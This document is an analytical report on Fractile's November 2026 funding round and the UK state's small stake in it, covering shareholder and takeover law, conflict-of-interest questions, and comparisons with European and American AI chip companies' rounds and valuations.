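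Fractile does best on design and place of work. If its engineers stay, Britain keeps people who know how to build advanced AI chips, and they could start or join other companies even if Fractile failed. But this advantage could shrink even if Fractile's ownership doesn't change, because the company is expanding in the United States and Taiwan and could do most of its future hiring there.

Britain's control is weakest in manufacturing. Tabahriti noted that the country's chip manufacturing industry is small compared with those in the United States and Asia, and the Hardware Plan acknowledges that the most advanced factories are concentrated in a few places abroad. The plan promises British designers better access to those factories, which could help Fractile get its chips made but would not bring production under British control.

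Britain's ownership position is also weak. Shareholders from before November still own most of Fractile, but their individual holdings are not public. Goodwin may have a large stake and considerable influence, in which case Fractile's future in Britain may depend more on his preferences than on the state's shares.

The state has more influence as a customer, though probably less than Anthropic. An equal share of the December purchase contracts would bring Fractile about $65 million, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's reported order. Boardwave, a network for software executives, says that under the government's purchasing model, companies keep their intellectual property and the state gets only the right to use it. The government could therefore run the chips it buys but could not have another company make more.

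### Graphcore and Arm

Graphcore, a Bristol company founded in 2016, was once Britain's best-known challenger to Nvidia. It failed to win enough customers, and SoftBank bought it in July 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put in. Graphcore kept its Bristol headquarters, but has since announced a large expansion in India. SoftBank gained control of the technology and future investment, although many of the jobs and skills stayed in Britain.

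A small public stake would probably not have prevented the sale, because Graphcore needed money and a shareholder with 1% could not have supplied enough. Large orders might have helped more. In 2023 Graphcore's chief executive, Nigel Toon, urged the government to reserve part of its supercomputer budget for British chips. The government instead filled Isambard-AI, its new supercomputer in Bristol, with Nvidia processors.

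The December contracts suggest that ministers have learned from this. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* argues that buying from startups early gives them revenue and credibility. But orders alone would not have saved Graphcore if its chips were uncompetitive, and Fractile's chips will have to be competitive too.

Arm is a harder case for the government because it succeeded under foreign ownership. SoftBank bought Arm for about £24 billion in 2016 and made legally binding promises to keep its headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British workforce within five years. The promises expired in 2021. Two years later Arm listed its shares in New York, although British ministers had lobbied for London.

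Regulators have had more influence over Arm than any small shareholder could. Nvidia agreed to buy it in 2020 but gave up in 2022, after competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union objected. Britain helped stop the deal without owning any of Arm, which then belonged entirely to SoftBank and an investment fund it managed.

The Hardware Plan celebrates Arm as Britain's most valuable company without discussing who owns it. If Arm counts as a British success, the government cares more about where a company has its headquarters and engineers than about who owns its shares, and buying shares in Fractile is an odd way to pursue its aims. If foreign ownership is a serious loss, Arm is an example of what the government should want to avoid. The government can reasonably say it wants to keep both the work and the profits in Britain, but a stake of well under 1% secures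 very little of either.

### What a small shareholder can block

Under British company law, a shareholder's power depends mainly on its share of the votes. The table shows what each stake would cost at Fractile's reported $7 billion valuation, assuming one vote per share and enough willing sellers.

| Share of votes | Main power | Cost at the November price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting | £262 million |
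| Just over 25% | Block changes to the company's articles | £1.31 billion |
| Just over 50% | Appoint and remove directors | £2.62 billion |
| 75% | Change the articles | £3.93 billion |

The Sovereign AI Fund's whole budget of about £640 million would buy roughly 12% of Fractile, less than half the stake the fund would need to block changes to the company's articles of association.

Even a 25% stake might not stop a sale. Venture-backed companies usually have a "drag-along" clause, which forces the remaining shareholders to sell once a specified majority has accepted an offer, so that a small shareholder can't hold up the deal. Any shareholder can go to court if the majority treats it unfairly, but selling to a foreign buyer at a fair price would not normally count as unfair treatment.

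The state would have more power in a vote limited to Series C shareholders. If Series C shares form a separate class, changing their rights would normally require approval from three quarters of that class, so an investor with just over 25% could block the change. A stake of that size would have cost about £135 million. The state could have this veto if it invested the "hundreds of millions of pounds" reported by the Telegraph, but not if it invested the much smaller sums that seem likely. The veto would protect the terms of the shares but would not necessarily cover a sale of the company.

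Governments can also negotiate special rights that do not depend on the size of their stake. Britain's "golden shares" in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce limit foreign ownership, among other things. A golden share in Fractile would normally appear in its articles of association, while promises about jobs or research could be made in a private agreement.

The Cabinet Office did not announce any such right or a binding commitment by Fractile to stay in Britain, though it mentioned the company's plans to expand in Bristol. According to the UK government, the fund obtained a right of first refusal on future investments in several other startups that received public computing time. That right lets the fund buy shares before others can, but does not let it block a takeover.

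### What takeover law adds

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers a much stronger power over Fractile than the shares do. In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI and computing hardware, a buyer must get approval before its stake rises above 25%, 50% or 75%. Fractile almost certainly falls within one of these sectors. A deal completed without the required approval has no legal effect.

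Ministers can also examine smaller stakes that give an investor material influence over a company, as well as purchases of assets such as chip designs. They can approve a deal, attach conditions, block it or order the buyer to undo it. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

The Act allows ministers to intervene only for reasons of national security, so they could not block a sale simply to keep profits or ordinary jobs in Britain. It did not stop SoftBank from buying Graphcore, and it might not stop a company from another friendly country from buying Fractile. Even when ministers do intervene, the technology may remain under foreign ownership. In 2022 they ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory. The American company Vishay bought the factory, and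 the Hardware Plan now lists Vishay's operations among Britain's strengths.

The Series C probably didn't require approval under the 25% rule, since all the new investors together bought only about 10%. An existing shareholder already close to the limit could have been an exception.

Other laws would apply to a full takeover. Competition authorities could investigate if the buyer were a large chip or cloud company such as Alphabet, whose fund CapitalG already owns Fractile shares. SoftBank's promises about Arm relied on the Takeover Code, which mainly covers publicly traded companies and would not normally apply to Fractile while it is private. Export controls could restrict where Fractile sends certain chips or designs. None of these laws would stop Fractile from opening a large office in California and gradually moving its research there.

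### What the public money changed

Additionality is the difference between what happened with public money and what would have happened without it. Public money appears to have made little difference to the size of this round. Bloomberg's sources had named all four private leads by August, and a company with that backing could probably have replaced the state's £10 million, less than 2% of the total. If other investors wanted more shares than Fractile was willing to sell, the state's money displaced private money.

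In an answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, Narayan said the government will judge the fund on tests including how well it anchors companies in Britain and how much private capital it mobilises. Counting the whole of Fractile's round as mobilised capital would be misleading unless the public bodies had helped to persuade the other investors. The investors' dated offers, and any record of how Fractile divided the shares among them, would settle whether they had.

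Government backing can help an unknown company because customers and investors may assume that officials have examined it closely. Fractile was no longer unknown, and Anthropic's interest is better evidence about the chip than an official endorsement. The endorsement could still help Fractile with public-sector or defence customers.

ARIA's £5 million award to Fractile in 2024 may have made more difference than the shares bought in 2026. Shortly before the award, Fractile's design existed only in simulations. The award was worth more than a third of the $17.5 million that investors were known to have put in by then.

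The fund says on its website that "Any serious VC can write a cheque" and promises help that only the state can give. It offers 1 million free GPU hours, which would be worth £2 million at a hypothetical £2 an hour. That amount is useful to a young startup but minor for Fractile. Access to ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab, which tests new AI hardware on realistic tasks, could be more useful to a chip company, especially if the lab published the results.

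The state's order for chips may help Fractile more than any of this, but the company probably didn't need a public shareholder to get it. Lumai won part of the same £146.8 million, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade mentions Sovereign AI Fund investments only in Fractile and Olix. The chips are due to go into use in early 2028, according to the former science department's notice *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*. That leaves Fractile little room for delay after its planned 2027 launch.

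Fractile announced its £100 million British spending plan in February, two months before the Sovereign AI Fund launched. The fund's investment therefore did not prompt the original plan, although it might lead Fractile to expand it. The business department expects 450 new jobs across Fractile, Olix and Lumai, but links them to the purchase contracts, not the shares. Measuring the effect of the shares would require comparing Fractile's British hiring with its plans from before the public bodies invested. Even that comparison would overstate the benefit to Britain, because some of the engineers would have found other good jobs in the country anyway.

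The clearest change is that taxpayers will now share directly in any rise in Fractile's value. But a 0.2% stake earns only £2 of every £1,000 of that rise, before any later dilution. Taxes could easily bring in more. If half of the £100 million spending plan went on salaries and a third of that came back in tax, the Treasury would collect about £17 million without owning any shares, although it would have received some of this anyway if the same people had worked elsewhere in Britain.

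### The conflict-of-interest criticism

Suzanne Ashman became the Sovereign AI Fund's managing partner in May 2026 after a decade in venture capital, including as a general partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude, two funds run by the investment group Phoenix Court. Williamson (2026) reported in *Revealed* on 4 December that she could profit personally from three startups in the Sovereign AI Fund's portfolio. The report draws on documents that the business department mistakenly attached to its reply to a freedom of information request.

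Ashman has a right to part of the profits (carried interest) of the Phoenix Court funds that invested in two of the startups, Olix and CuspAI. She invested in the third startup herself. It is not confirmed whether that startup is Fractile. Neither LocalGlobe nor Latitude is among Fractile's named investors, so she has no known link to Fractile through her former employer.

The fund says Ashman takes no part in decisions that could involve a real or perceived conflict with her interests. According to Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), she agreed the safeguards with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. The statement adds that she was chosen from more than 60 candidates and that ministers played no part in her appointment.

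Someone with an interest in Olix who stepped aside from decisions about it could still have a reason to oppose support for Fractile, because both companies design inference chips and compete for investment and public contracts. There is no evidence that anyone opposed support for this reason, and the fund did invest in Fractile. Kant spoke for the fund in the announcement, which is weak evidence that she handled the deal instead of Ashman.

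The fund's chair, James Wise, has a clearer link to Fractile through Balderton. The fund's register of interests and the minutes of the meeting where it approved the Fractile investment, including who left the room, would show whether it handled both cases properly.

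## How the round compares with other AI chip raises

Fractile's $720 million is the largest known equity round by a European AI chip designer. The next largest, raised by its London rival Olix in August 2026, was $312 million, less than half as much. A European company in the wider AI hardware industry has raised more: the London data centre company Nscale raised $1.1 billion in September 2025. Fractile's round is large but not exceptional by American standards.

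### What to compare

This comparison covers only single rounds in which investors bought shares, because companies add up their total funding in different ways and the largest totals are often the least comparable. Axelera AI (2026), a Dutch chip designer, reported in February that it had attracted over $450 million since 2021, but that total includes grants and loans as well as equity. Grants do not require investors to value the company, and loans have to be repaid.

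Sums are in dollars, converted at the exchange rate at the time of each round. Axelera's February round, for example, was worth €211 million, according to the EIC Scaling Club, an EU-funded network of growing technology companies. That was about $250 million at the time but would have been about $243 million at September's rate. Such differences can change the order of the smaller rounds but not Fractile's position.

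Valuations should all be post-money, but companies and newspapers often leave the basis out. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions below.

Product stage also matters, because a company with customers has already overcome several of the risks that Fractile still faces. Here, stage means whether the company had delivered chips to customers by the time of its round.

Whether Fractile's round is a record depends mostly on what counts as AI hardware. A chip designer spends its money on engineers, test chips and eventually production. A company like Nscale builds data centres, fills them with other companies' chips and rents out the computing power. One large site can cost billions of dollars, so data centre companies need bigger rounds than chip designers, even if their technology is ordinary. Nscale is more a potential customer of Fractile than a competitor.

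### The largest European rounds

The table lists the largest known rounds by European designers of AI chips.

| Company | Date | Sum | Valuation | Public investors | Had it shipped chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractile (UK) | November 2026 | $720 million | About $7 billion, reported | Sovereign AI Fund, British Business Bank | No |
| Olix (UK) | August 2026 | $312 million | $3.3 billion | Sovereign AI Fund | No |
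| Axelera AI (Netherlands) | February 2026 | Over $250 million | Undisclosed | EU, Dutch, Belgian and Italian bodies | Yes |
| Euclyd (Netherlands) | September 2026 | Over $230 million | Undisclosed | Scaleup Europe Fund, which is partly public | No |
| Graphcore (UK) | December 2020 | $222 million | $2.77 billion | None known | Yes |
| Olix (UK) | February 2026 | $220 million | Just over $1 billion | None known | No |
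| Fractile (UK) | May 2026 | $220 million | About $1 billion | NATO Innovation Fund | No |

Six of the seven rounds took place in 2026. The exception is Graphcore's, which the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan led at the end of 2020. American consumer prices have risen by about a quarter since then, so Graphcore's $222 million would be roughly $280 million in today's money, which would put it third.

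The evidence is better for some rows than for others. Olix published the amount it raised and its valuation, while Fractile published only the amount. Euclyd's figure comes from its own press release, in which EUCLYD (2026) wrote that it had "signed" the round, so investors may have committed the money without having paid all of it. Axelera did not publish a valuation, but the EIC Scaling Club described the round as a "near-unicorn" moment, which suggests a valuation a little under $1 billion.

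### Is it a record?

Fractile's round is the largest by a wide margin among European companies that design AI chips. Even the government's minimum figure of £500 million, about $667 million, is more than double Olix's round and exceeds the $532 million total of Olix's two rounds.

Axelera may soon move up the list but would not overtake Fractile. Dina (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report in *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M*, wrote that the company is in talks to raise $400 million and is also seeking hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. The grants would come through IPCEI, a European scheme for strategic technology projects that lets national governments pay larger subsidies than EU rules normally allow. If Axelera got everything it wants, the combined sum could exceed $720 million, but much of that would not be equity.

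Record claims can easily broaden when repeated, as Axelera's February round shows. The company claimed the largest investment ever in an "EU" AI semiconductor company, which excludes British companies. The EIC Scaling Club broadened this to the largest round in the European semiconductor industry. Reuters' *European AI chip startup Axelera raises additional $250 million* (2026) more cautiously called it one of the largest investments in a European AI chip firm. In dollars, the round exceeded Graphcore's in 2020 and Olix's two weeks earlier, so it was probably the European record for AI chip designers until a larger Olix round in August.

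Fractile's round is not a record if the comparison includes other kinds of AI company. Nscale, which builds data centres, has raised a larger round, and the French model developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, so Fractile's is not the largest European AI round either. The 2023 stock market listing of Arm, another British chip designer, was also larger, at almost $4.9 billion, but Arm received none of the money because SoftBank was selling shares it already owned.

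Stanciuc places Fractile among Britain's most valuable startups, alongside companies such as the financial app Revolut. That claim is about Fractile's valuation and doesn't depend on whether the round was a record.

### Olix, the state's other chip company

In February 2026 Olix raised $220 million at a valuation of just over $1 billion in a round led by Hummingbird Ventures, according to *OLIX Raises $220 Million in Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised Olix. The government calls this one of the largest Series A rounds ever raised by a British technology company. James Dacombe, who is 25, founded Olix in London in 2024 and also runs CoMind, which develops brain monitoring technology.

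Olix raised another $312 million in August at a valuation of $3.3 billion. UKTN's *UK chip firm OLIX valued at more than £2bn after major investment* (2026) converts those figures to £231.8 million and £2.45 billion. The New York firm Fundomo led the round, according to Dina's *A 25-year-old’s UK chip startup Olix triples to $3.3bn* (2026). Arm, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings also invested. Some coverage calls the round a Series C, but Olix calls it a Series B.

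Like Fractile, Olix is designing a chip without HBM for the decode stage of inference. Olix stores the model in SRAM across many chips, which exchange data as light. It promises more than 10,000 tokens a second per user for models with 100 billion parameters. That is over eight times the speed Felicis gave as Fractile's target, but Felicis did not specify a model size, and neither Olix nor Fractile has published measurements from a finished product. Olix plans to deliver its first chips to customers by the second half of 2027, nearly the same schedule as Fractile's.

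The Sovereign AI Fund announced its investment in Olix on 3 August, the same day as Olix's round. The UK government did not disclose the sum. If the fund paid its usual maximum of £10 million, it supplied about 4% of the round and owns about 0.4% of Olix. The same sum would have bought half as large a stake in Fractile.

Accounts differ on when the state fund first invested in Olix. Tech.eu's *UK chip startup Olix raises $312M at $3.3BN valuation* (2026) lists it among existing investors that increased their commitments, but the government and Sovereign AI's website (2026) presented the investment as new. The government's version is more likely, because it should know when it bought the shares. Olix's announcement also named six existing investors, and did not include the fund.

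One of the six was Phoenix Court, through which Suzanne Ashman has a financial interest in Olix. A new investor such as the state fund wants a low share price, while an existing holder benefits from a high one. But £10 million would have had little effect on the price of a $312 million round, and the fund says Ashman stays out of such decisions.

The state owned part of one British inference chip company by August and part of two by November. Owning part of both can be sensible for an investor that expects most of its companies to fail. If each company had a one in four chance of success and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 44% chance that at least one would succeed. The outcomes are not fully independent, since a fall in demand for inference chips or a much better product from Nvidia would hurt both. But the companies' technical risks differ. Fractile has to stack memory on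 logic without overheating it, and Olix has to make optical links work across whole racks of chips.

The government is backing both Fractile and Olix, which each have engineers in London and Bristol, so some public money may end up helping them outbid each other for the same people. Officials also have to decide how much hardware to order from each company while the state has an interest in the value of both. The government can manage this conflict of interest by publishing how it tests the chips and why it chooses one over the other.

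Olix is also the closest comparison for Fractile's valuation. Each company raised $220 million at a valuation of about $1 billion in 2026, Olix in February and Fractile in May. On 3 August, Olix announced a valuation of $3.3 billion. Just over two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Fractile was discussing a valuation of $6.5 billion before new money, about twice Olix's.

The most likely reason for the difference is Anthropic's planned order, since Olix named no customer in its August announcement. Fractile is also two years older than Olix. Neither company had a finished chip that outsiders could test, so Fractile's investors may just have been more optimistic. Nexithon Technologies' claim that Fractile has shipped the least silicon of three companies that include Olix is misleading, because Olix has not delivered any chips either.

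### Public money in the continental rounds

Public investors appear to have played a larger part in some continental rounds than in Fractile's. The clearest case is Euclyd, an Eindhoven company developing an inference chip for AI agents. Samsung, Somerset Capital Partners and the Scaleup Europe Fund jointly led its round of more than €200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *Euclyd raises $230M+ to develop chips for AI agents*). There is no sign that either British public body helped to lead Fractile's round.

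The European Commission set up the Scaleup Europe Fund, which combines public and private money and has a target size of €5 billion. Its other founding investors include Denmark's state export and investment fund, a Dutch pension fund and the insurer Allianz. EQT, a private equity firm, manages the fund and makes investment decisions independently and on market terms, according to the European Commission's *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments* (2026). The Euclyd round came six weeks after that announcement, so it was probably among the fund's first investments.

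The Scaleup Europe Fund can make much larger investments than Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, whose limit is £10 million (about €12 million). Novo Holdings, a Danish investor that committed €500 million to the Scaleup Europe Fund, says the fund's typical investment is €100 million or more, including later investments in the same company. If the fund supplied a third of Euclyd's €200 million, it invested more than five times the British limit, though only part of that money was public.

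Axelera's round was more like Fractile's, in that a private firm, Innovation Industries, led it and public bodies also invested. But Axelera's had four public investors: the European Innovation Council (EIC) Fund, the Dutch state investor Invest-NL, the Belgian state holding company SFPIM and Italy's CDP Venture Capital. All four had invested before. The EIC has supported Axelera since 2023, first through its programme for young companies and then through one for larger investments, according to the EIC's *Congratulations to Axelera AI, securing more than €200 million funding* (2026).

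None of the four published its contribution. The EIC's programme for larger investments allows up to €30 million per company, so the EIC Fund supplied at most about 14% of Axelera's €211 million if it stayed within that limit. The Sovereign AI Fund probably invested £10 million, about 2% of Fractile's round, although the British Business Bank could have added considerably more.

The continental bodies are also more open about what they hope to get. An investment manager at SFPIM said it wanted to strengthen Axelera's links with Belgium, particularly through research centres in Leuven. The British government has published no aim that specific for its Fractile shares. However, Axelera has public shareholders from at least three countries, and each presumably wants the next research centre in its own country.

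Public bodies hold large stakes in continental companies, but those companies have not had the largest rounds or the highest known valuations. Fractile and Olix raised more than Axelera and Euclyd, in rounds led by American firms and with apparently little state money. Public bodies may play a bigger role on the continent partly because private investors offer less there. If so, their money probably makes more difference to Axelera or Euclyd than the British state's money does to Fractile.

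### American rivals

Fractile's round is similar in size to those of several American companies. The table treats all valuations as post-money and leaves out stock market listings.

| Company | Date | Sum | Valuation | Part of the company sold | Product on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractile | November 2026 | $720 million | $7 billion | 10.3% | No |
| Etched | July 2026 | $300 million | $10.3 billion | 2.9% | Unclear |
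| Cerebras | February 2026 | $1 billion | $23 billion | 4.3% | Yes |
| d-Matrix | November 2025 | $275 million | $2 billion | 13.8% | Yes |
| Groq | September 2025 | $750 million | $6.9 billion | 10.9% | Yes |

Etched, which also designs inference chips, raised less than Fractile but at a higher valuation. In July it raised $300 million at a $10.3 billion valuation in a Series C led by Sequoia, according to Reuters' *AI chip startup Etched raises $300 million at $10.3 billion valuation* (2026). Its valuation had doubled in seven months, according to Dina's *Etched raises $300M at a $10.3B valuation, SK Hynix in* (2026). Nexithon Technologies reports that Etched has since raised $700 million at a $21 billion valuation, but gives no date or source, so the figures need confirmation. If they are right, Etched's valuation doubled again in less than four months, and Etched raised almost as much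 as Fractile while selling only about 3% of the company.

Two of the largest makers of memory chips have invested in other AI chip companies. SK Hynix joined Etched's July round, and Samsung has backed Axelera and Euclyd. Although Fractile's chip depends on custom DRAM, none of the company's named investors is a memory manufacturer. Fractile can still buy memory under an ordinary contract, but a supplier that owns shares in a small customer has an extra reason to reserve capacity for it when memory is scarce.

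d-Matrix, the company with the most similar technology, had a much lower valuation. It is also developing a chip with stacked DRAM, and it was already selling an earlier accelerator, Corsair, when it raised money in November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup d-Matrix raises $275M to speed up inference with in-memory compute* (2025) put its valuation at $2 billion. Temasek, Singapore's state investor, was one of three leads, so American rounds can include state money too, though here it came from a foreign state.

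A year later, investors paid three and a half times as much for Fractile. They may have thought its design was better, but valuations across the industry had also risen. Cerebras is the best example because investors valued it several times. It was valued at $8.1 billion in September 2025 and $23 billion in February 2026, then went public in May at more than $56 billion, according to Nexithon Technologies. Its valuation rose sevenfold in eight months, similar to Fractile's sevenfold rise in six months.

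Cerebras had stronger reasons for its rise. It had sold complete systems for years, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy computing power from it in a deal reportedly worth more than $10 billion. Anthropic's planned order from Fractile is about a fortieth of that. As a listed company, Cerebras also has to publish audited accounts, which let investors check its sales. Fractile had no sales when it raised its round.

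Groq's last funding round, $750 million at a $6.9 billion valuation, was close to Fractile's in both size and valuation. But Groq already had its own chips in data centres and sold access to them over the internet. Three months later, in December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, reportedly for about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation. The deal probably encouraged investors to pay more for other inference chip companies in 2026. Investors who bought into Fractile at $7 billion could hope for a similar deal even if Fractile never became a large independent business.

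The Groq deal also made Nvidia a more direct competitor. Nvidia now has a processor, the Groq 3 LPX, that is optimised for decode and has a large pool of SRAM, like Olix's planned chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *Netflix co-founder backs $312M round for optical inference appliance maker Olix* (2026). Fractile will therefore need to compare its chip with more than GPUs to show that it is ahead. Nvidia reportedly paid about 28 times as much for Groq's technology and staff as Fractile raised in its Series C.

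### Size, price and maturity

Fractile's round was so large mostly because of the company's high valuation. Fractile sold 10.3% of the company, compared with about 9% for Olix in August and 8% for Graphcore in 2020. If Fractile had sold the same stake at Olix's valuation, it would have raised about $340 million, only slightly more than Olix did. The record sum therefore adds little to what the valuation already shows about investors' confidence.

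Valuations of European AI chip companies have not tracked how established their businesses are. Axelera had delivered products to 500 customers by February and was apparently worth less than $1 billion, while Fractile had delivered to none and was worth about seven times as much. Part of the reason is that investors will pay more for a small chance in a very large market than for steady sales in a smaller one. Axelera built its business on chips for devices such as cameras, robots and drones, while Fractile is aiming at the data centres where AI companies spend most of their money.

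The date of a round seems to affect a company's valuation at least as much as its product does. d-Matrix and Groq were already selling chips in late 2025, when their valuations were no higher than Fractile's a year later. Fractile's price therefore looks less unusual, since its investors were paying roughly what others were paying in 2026. But those other valuations are not independent evidence that the price is right, because all these companies would lose value if investors became less enthusiastic about inference chips.

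When Graphcore raised its $222 million in 2020, it had a working product, and investors were about as enthusiastic about AI chips as they are now. It raised roughly $700 million in total but did not win enough customers to stay independent. Fractile has now raised about $980 million and will need to spend some of it to reach the stage Graphcore had reached in 2020.
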